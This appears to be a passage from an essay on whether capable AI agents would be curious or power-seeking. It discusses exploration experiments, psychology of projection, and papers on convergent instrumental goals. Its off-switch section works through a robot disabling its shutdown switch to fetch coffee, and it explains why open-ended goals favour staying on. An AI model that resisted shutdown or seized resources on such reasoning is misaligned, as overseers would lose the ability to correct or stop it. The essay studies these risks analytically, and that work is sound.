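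The commenter who expected powerful minds to have curiosity drives by default said that such drives add to a learner's reward and let it improve by free play. *Montezuma's Revenge* supports this. A weak learner with little prior knowledge and a distant reward needs some other reward to make it explore, and a reward for surprise is easy to add. But the agent there lacked most of Branwen's alternatives, since it had no recordings of people playing and no experience from other games. The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to, and which is right about a particular machine depends on how much its designers can give it at the start.

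The drive may also be temporary. Some AI researchers would give a humanlike AI strong curiosity in its "childhood" and gradually reduce it to nothing, because the AI would by then have learned better ways to decide what to investigate. DeepMind took a step in this direction with Agent57 (2020), the first program to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a common test set. Agent57 had a curiosity bonus, but a separate controller learned from the score how much weight to give it in each game, so curiosity remained a means to a higher score. An agent with a fixed weight would keep seeking surprise even after this stopped helping.

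### Language models and inherited motives

Language models learn mainly by predicting human writing, which is full of curiosity and complaints of boredom, but they don't necessarily explore much themselves. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy and colleagues told models to choose repeatedly among five buttons. In the harder version, the best button gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 often settled on one button early and never went back to the best one. GPT-4 explored satisfactorily in only one setup, where the researchers suggested exploring, asked it to reason step by step, and summarised its results so far.

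Schmied and colleagues, in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), found a similar weakness in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the largest one to work out the upper confidence bound rule, which gives a bonus to neglected options, and then to act. Its reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time, but even then it chose the option with the best record so far in 58 per cent of cases and the option the rule recommended in only 21 per cent.

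Models that reason at length before they act have explored better. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), Pan and colleagues had models play *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most models did worse than people, but OpenAI's o1 did far better. Engineers can also train exploration directly. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), Jiang and colleagues train a model over several attempts at the same task, so that what it learns in an early attempt can earn it reward in a later one, which gives it an instrumental reason to explore. Newer models have replaced nearly all of those in these experiments, so the scores are little evidence of what current models can do. They do show that a model can be trained on a great deal of human writing about curiosity without exploring as a curious person would.

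Anthropic has also studied what its models appear to like. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), when the model was offered choices between tasks, its most consistent preference was to avoid harmful ones. When two copies of the model were left to talk about anything they liked, 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence, and many went on to thanks and spiritual remarks. One would expect a lover of novelty to choose more varied subjects, but the copies had no memory of earlier conversations, so they had no chance to get tired of this one.

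A model's statement that it is curious is even weaker evidence, because its developer may have trained it to say so. In *Claude's Character* (2024), Anthropic described training its models to have traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Even without that training, a model might sound curious because it learned language from text written by curious people.

Bostrom anticipated part of this in 2012 with "predictability through inheritance", one of his three ways of predicting what a superintelligence will want. A digital mind made directly from a human template, for example by copying a brain in fine detail, might have the motives of the person copied and keep some of them after becoming far more intelligent. He advised caution, because the copying or the later improvements could easily corrupt those motives.

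Bostrom had brain copies in mind, and training on text is a much looser kind of copying. A brain copy would reproduce whatever makes a person get bored, whereas a language model learns from what people wrote about boredom and may reproduce the words by a quite different process. The text is also a skewed sample, because people write mostly about what they find worth writing about. Still, inheritance gives a reason to expect some humanlike motives in a machine trained on text, or at least a good imitation of them.

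A language model's statement that it loves discovery gives no reason to expect that motive in every rational agent. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that nearly all capable learners come to love discovery, and an 80 per cent chance that this is mostly a human peculiarity. Because the model learned from humans, it would probably produce the statement in either case, say with probability 0.95. Your estimate should therefore stay at 20 per cent.

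A machine with no human data and no built-in bonus for surprise might keep investigating things long after this had stopped helping it. That would be evidence that nearly all capable learners come to love discovery. If the chance of seeing it is 0.95 when that claim is true and 0.1 when it is false, an initial estimate of 0.2 for the claim should rise to (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 70 per cent. The agents that played *Super Mario Bros.* had no human data either, but they don't provide this evidence, because their designers had made surprise their only reward.

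## Whether people project their own motives, and which predictions that discredits

Until someone observes a powerful machine mind, people predicting what it will want have to rely largely on what seems natural to them. Yudkowsky distrusts these intuitions because he thinks people attribute human motives to minds of every kind without noticing.

One of Yudkowsky's examples, which Bostrom quotes, comes from the covers of old science fiction magazines, where a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. Nothing in such a creature's evolutionary history would make it desire human women. Yudkowsky suggests that the artist never considered what the alien would want. The artist found the woman attractive, treated attractiveness as a property of hers, like height, and assumed the alien would respond to it. People can make the same mistake with the word "boring". When Musk calls Mars boring,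 the sentence has the same grammar as "Mars is cold", but he is describing the planet's effect on him, and a geologist might be enthralled by it.

The covers are weak evidence of what anybody believed, because publishers wanted to sell magazines and an artist could have known that a giant insect would be attracted to its own kind. Psychologists have tested more directly whether people judge others by themselves.

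### Guessing what other people would do

Ross, Greene and House, in *The “False Consensus Effect”* (1977), gave each of 320 Stanford students one of four short stories. In one, a man secretly films you outside a supermarket saying that you like shopping there, then asks to use the film in an advertisement. The students estimated how many of their peers would agree, and then said what they would do themselves. Those who would agree estimated 75.6 per cent on average, compared with 57.3 per cent among those who would refuse. Over all four stories, the gap was about 17 percentage points.

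In another study, 80 students answered questions about their habits, opinions and expectations, and guessed how other students would answer. Those who preferred brown bread estimated that 52.5 per cent of students did too, while those who preferred white bread estimated that 37.4 per cent of students preferred brown. On 32 of the 34 usable questions, students who gave an answer thought it was more common than other students did, but only half of the differences passed even a lenient test of statistical significance.

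Ross and colleagues also gave 80 students a real choice about whether to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". On average, the 48 who agreed thought that 62 per cent of students would do so, and the 32 who refused thought that 33 per cent would. Since 60 per cent did agree, the willing students' average estimate was nearly right.

The students who refused also drew stronger conclusions about the character of someone who had agreed than about that of someone who had refused. People seem to feel that a choice needs explaining mainly when they wouldn't have made it. If the same is true of motives, a curious person will want an explanation for why a machine would lack curiosity but not for why it would have any.

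The basic effect has held up well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated two of the stories with more than 7,000 people each and found gaps of 26 and 24 points. It failed to reproduce several other well-known results, including a claim that people reason better when the print is hard to read.

It is less clear that the effect is a mistake. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that your own choice is evidence about other people's. Suppose you have no idea how many people would agree to appear in the advertisement, so every percentage from 0 to 100 seems equally likely. The best estimate after observing some people is:

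estimated share = (number who agreed + 1) / (number observed + 2)

If you have observed only yourself, and you would agree, you should estimate that 2/3 of people would agree. Someone who would refuse should estimate 1/3. Both have reasoned correctly, but their estimates differ by 33 points, more than the gaps in these experiments. The difference should nearly disappear as they learn about other people. If each also knows that 49 out of 98 others agreed, their estimates should be 50.5 and 49.5 per cent. In later experiments, people still favoured their own choice even when they had statistics about others, so some of the effect does look like bias.

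Dawes's reasoning works only if you come from the same population as the people you are guessing about. Bostrom remarks that Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher, and Benny Hill, a slapstick comedian, seem vastly different but had nearly identical brains. Your own curiosity is therefore reasonable evidence about your neighbour's, but much weaker evidence about an alien's. Bostrom thinks we could still guess at some of an alien's motives if it had evolved. It might well care about food, injury and its offspring, and it might resent free-riders if it belonged to a social species. Those guesses rely on natural selection having shaped both the alien and us. It need not have shaped an artificial mind, which Bostrom says could be far less humanlike than any alien.

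### Starting from your own view

People usually know that others differ from them and try to allow for it. Epley, Keysar and colleagues, in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004), proposed that we start from our own view and move away from it in small steps, stopping once an estimate seems plausible, which tends to be too early.

In one of their five experiments, 61 students tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and then estimated what percentage of people could tell the drinks apart without being told. The right answer was about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, but the students said 64.8 per cent. Others, who could win a $50 gift certificate for the most accurate estimate, said 54.4 per cent.

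Having more time to answer also helped. In one experiment, 96 students listened to ambiguous phone messages, such as one in which a man tells a friend that he has to see a comedian for himself "to believe how hilarious he really is". The students knew whether the man had loved or hated the show, but the friend didn't. Students who had three seconds to answer expected the friend to hear sarcasm in 66 per cent of the messages when they knew the experience had been bad, and in 28 per cent when they knew it had been good. For students who took their time, the figures were 50 and 45 per cent, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

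The last experiment tested where people stop adjusting away from their own interpretation. The 78 students estimated what percentage of people would take a message as sincere, some by giving a range of plausible answers and others by giving a single figure. Among those with no time limit who knew about a bad experience, the average range was 59 to 73 per cent and the average single answer was 61. For a good experience, the range was 64 to 78 and the single answer was 78. In both cases the single answer was at or near the end of the range closest to the students' own interpretation.

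The plausible range could be enormous for a mind we know almost nothing about, so someone who stopped at the near edge might be very wrong. But this is a guess, and Epley and colleagues say their model may apply less to radically different groups, because people may consider their own view irrelevant to those groups.

Later findings on how people adjust are mixed. *The emergence of egocentric biases when comparing others* reports that people took longer to estimate someone else's preference when their estimate was further from their own preference, as the model predicts. But in *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules*, people resisted the bias better when they imagined what another person saw than when they worked out alone how a filter had changed a colour. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two attempts to replicate a related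 2006 paper by Epley and Thomas Gilovich. One failed. The other, which had mixed results, found that starting points reliably influence estimates but advised caution about claims that particular conditions strengthen or weaken that influence.

All of these experiments involved humans judging other humans. They make it plausible that people project their motives onto machines, but they don't measure how much.

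### Beetles that ate their young

Yudkowsky's favourite example of projection among scientists concerns animal populations. In the early 1960s some biologists, notably Vero Wynne-Edwards, held that animals limit their breeding so that their group doesn't run out of food. Most biologists later rejected this as a general explanation, because an animal that breeds freely in a group of restrained breeders leaves more offspring than the rest. Restraint therefore tends to disappear unless whole groups die out quickly enough to offset that advantage.

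In the 1970s Michael Wade created such conditions artificially. He kept flour beetles in many small, separate populations and counted the adults every 37 days. In one branch of the experiment, he founded each new generation only from the populations with the fewest adults. These beetles became more inclined to eat eggs and larvae, though they should have become considerate parents if selection among groups has that effect. The cannibalism kept numbers down very effectively, but fertility and other traits seem to have changed as well.

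Yudkowsky thinks the biologists came up with the solution a decent person would choose and then credited nature with it. He may be too hard on them. Wynne-Edwards had spent years observing birds, and his main error, about which traits spread, is one that someone could make without being sentimental. But the beetles do show how easily people overlook solutions they find repulsive. The problem was only to keep the population small, and restraint was not part of it. Delight is likewise not part of the problem of finding out what is useful.

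### Aliens who make pentagons

People can sometimes imagine a very different mind without judging it by human standards. In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues described aliens who care nothing for friendship or love and want only to make as many equilateral pentagons as possible. Participants read about an act, such as stabbing a passer-by to test a new knife, and then considered two individuals who disagreed about whether it was wrong. One was always a fellow student, and the other was a second student, a member of an isolated tribe, or one of the aliens.

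Participants rated how much they agreed that at least one of the two must be mistaken. They mostly agreed when both were students, agreed less when one came from the tribe, and tended to disagree when one was an alien. Someone who assumed that human morality applies to every intelligent being would have said that the alien, or at least one of the two, was wrong about the stabbing.

This counts against the idea that people always universalise their values. But Sarkissian and colleagues told participants what the aliens wanted, whereas Yudkowsky's complaint is about what people assume when they haven't been told. A researcher could test that by describing an alien's intelligence, saying nothing about its goals, and asking how it spends its free time. If most people said it studied the stars or read books, Yudkowsky would have better evidence than the magazine covers.

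### What a biased origin proves

If projection fully explains why people find it obvious that any intelligent being would be curious, they would find it obvious whether or not it was true. Its seeming obvious is then no evidence for it, though it could still be true. Similarly, if a man at a party always assumes that everyone else is hungry when he is, we should ignore his opinion. The other guests may still be hungry, but we would have to find out when they last ate.

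Biologists who pictured animals considerately limiting their breeding were wrong about the general rule, but restraint does evolve under some conditions. In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues reported that a virus that infects bacteria evolved something like restraint when it could spread only between neighbouring populations. Here too, nobody could have worked out those conditions from the biologists' motives for believing in restraint.

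Tyler argued from the mathematics of search that boredom is universal, and Velleman argued from an account of action that the wish for self-understanding is. Both may have liked their conclusions because they enjoy finding things out. That would be a reason to check their arguments carefully, especially where they infer motive from behaviour, but a critic would still have to identify a step that fails.

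### Whether the fear of powerful machines is a projection too

Critics of Yudkowsky have made the same charge of projection against him. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that stories of AI disaster project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He sees no reason why a very clever machine would want to depose its masters, since being able to solve problems is different from wanting power. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, argued similarly in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans want to dominate one another because we descend from social primates, among whom high rank brought advantages. They argued that a machine without that history would not want this unless somebody built the desire in.

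Yudkowsky accepts nearly all of this, and he has to agree that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't enjoy giving orders. But Pinker, Zador and LeCun conclude that it wouldn't take control, which repeats the false dilemma about curiosity. An agent that doesn't love power may still seek it as a means to something else, just as a caretaker may carry every key in the building only because he needs to reach the boilers.

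Stephen Omohundro gave the second kind of explanation in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a chess-playing robot, if its designers took no precautions, would resist being turned off and try to get more computing power, because both would help it win at chess. Bostrom's convergent instrumental values generalise the idea. He discusses five, which would apply to a paperclip maximiser roughly as follows:

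| Means | Why it would help | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | A working agent can make more clips | A better machine with the same goal can take over |
| Keeping its present goal | A future self that wants staples will make staples | Others will cooperate only if it changes its goal |
| Improving its own thinking | Better plans produce more clips | It can get good advice more cheaply |
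| Improving its technology | Better machines waste less wire | The research uses more than it saves |
| Acquiring resources | Clips need steel and energy | Guarding the steel takes more than the steel is worth |

No entry in the middle column mentions ambition, fear or greed. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but he defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might sometimes resist, whereas people file their tax returns without feeling any such urge. The word also makes Omohundro's claim easy to confuse with the one Pinker rejects.

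### Fetching the coffee

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares applies his distinction between behaviour and motive to survival. He borrows computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot could work out that being hit by a truck would stop it from delivering the coffee, and reject any plan that involved walking in front of one, so it would survive without a survival instinct. Soares calls imagining that the robot would fear death "the bad kind of anthropocentrism".

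The same calculation applies to an off switch. Suppose a robot gets 1 unit of utility for delivering the coffee, and there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch takes effort worth 0.01 units. The robot's expected utility is 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch.

When Russell used a similar example in a public exchange in 2019, LeCun replied that designers would have to be very foolish not to add safeguards to a powerful machine's goals, and that the robot has no further reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. Both points hold in some cases. If disabling the switch also brings a penalty of 0.1, the expected utility of disabling it falls to 0.89, and the robot leaves the switch alone. But the penalty has to increase with the value of the coffee. If the coffee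 is worth 10 units, leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 9.5, and disabling it has 10 − 0.01 − 0.1 = 9.89, so the robot disables it again. And a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible is never complete, so an agent with that goal always has a reason to stay on.

In a comment under Soares's post, Branwen says that a learning system won't come to care about self-preservation if its training includes no long-term rewards within a single run, because it has nothing worth surviving for. So the prediction of self-preservation depends on what kind of goal an agent has and how far into the future that goal extends.

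Another commenter there compared the robot with himself. He would accept death if it achieved the things he most cares about, but even then he would rather not die. The robot in the example has no such reluctance, and would step in front of a truck if being crushed would somehow get the coffee delivered.

### Goals drawn at random

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to work out how many goals would make survival or power useful. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many simplified worlds, most possible goals are best served by keeping options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

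For example, suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes has a random value between 0 and 1, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the better choice with probability 3/4. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 99/100.

The result changes if staying on leads to one of the three outcomes by chance. The agent then compares one random value with the average of three, and either is equally likely to be higher, so half of all possible goals would favour shutdown. Continuing to exist gives an agent no general advantage unless it can also influence what happens next.

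In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow asked a similar question about which choices are more likely to be rational for an agent whose desires are picked at random. He found that such agents tend towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve their present desires, and choices that give them more options later. The first tendency can be quite weak. Suppose an agent has three options. Two have guaranteed outcomes, and the third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. If the outcomes' values are random, as before, the coin toss is best with probability 7/24, or about 29 per cent, compared with a third if there were no such tendency.

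Gallow found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as survival and acquiring resources. He concluded that his results support the prediction of catastrophe at most weakly. One possible reply is that nobody will choose a machine's goals at random. Choosing them deliberately could make the danger smaller or larger. A company might build a machine whose goal is to shut down whenever its owner asks, or one whose goal is to earn as much money as possible, for which resources are useful.

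In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney concluded that there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but that it may not help us much in predicting behaviour. We often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. For example, controlling all the world's steel would be more useful to a paperclip maximiser than controlling all its hospitals, but a machine that wanted to cure diseases would have more use for the hospitals. Tarsney thinks the prediction is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with that much power would have both the steel and the hospitals, so it could do whatever an agent with only one of them could do.

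These doubts are more serious than Pinker's. Gallow and Tarsney ask whether power is a useful means to most ends, and their answers suggest that some writers have exaggerated its usefulness. But exaggerating it isn't the same as projecting a human desire for dominance onto other agents.

### The same rule for hopes and fears

In both disputes, the rule should be to derive an agent's behaviour from the problem it faces and to add no motive that the derivation does not need. We can then expect many capable agents to explore when exploring is worthwhile, but the derivation gives us no reason to expect them to enjoy it. We can also expect many of them to avoid shutdown when they have unfinished work and can influence the outcome, but not to dread death, resent captivity or wish for high rank. The same rule excludes the more comforting assumption that a machine without ambition would be placid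 and easy to live with, since placidity is a human temperament too.

*Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* uses chess as a comparison. Good players protect their pawns when this helps them win. They don't need a separate urge to do so, and would probably play worse if they were fond of their pawns.

The rule weakens hopes about curiosity more than it weakens fears about power. Someone who hopes that a superintelligence would fill the future with discovery needs it to value discovery even after discovery stops being useful, whereas someone who fears that it will take our steel needs only to predict its behavior. Losing the steel would harm us just as much if the machine felt no greed. But the rule alone doesn't justify the fear. The machine must also have goals that our resources would serve, a realistic chance of taking those resources, and too little concern for us to leave them alone.

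Hopes that an AI would share other human motives face the same difficulty as the hope about curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the argument that an AI would value fairness, since a cheat gets a bad reputation and loses trading partners. But this gives an AI a reason to deal honestly with a partner only if that partner could find out about cheating and refuse to deal with it again. Another reader of Soares's post suggested that vengeance and kindness work similarly, since a mind could threaten or help others because it was useful, without wanting to punish them or feeling any warmth.

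The rule applies when all we know about an agent is that it is capable. If we also know how it came about, we may have separate evidence of its motives, as with an evolved alien or a machine that learned from human writing.

Sometimes an agent's existing goals give it reason to adopt a new final goal. Bostrom describes an agent that could make profitable deals if others trusted it to keep its side once it had what it wanted. If they can inspect its goals, the agent has reason to make keeping its promises a final goal and let them check. It would then keep its word even when breaking it would be more profitable. A love of discovery could in principle arise in the same way. If a foundation lent its telescopes only to machines that it had verified to value knowledge for its own sake, a paperclip maximiser that badly needed a telescope might adopt that value. But it would do so only if it expected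 the telescope to add more paperclips than its new interest in knowledge would take away.
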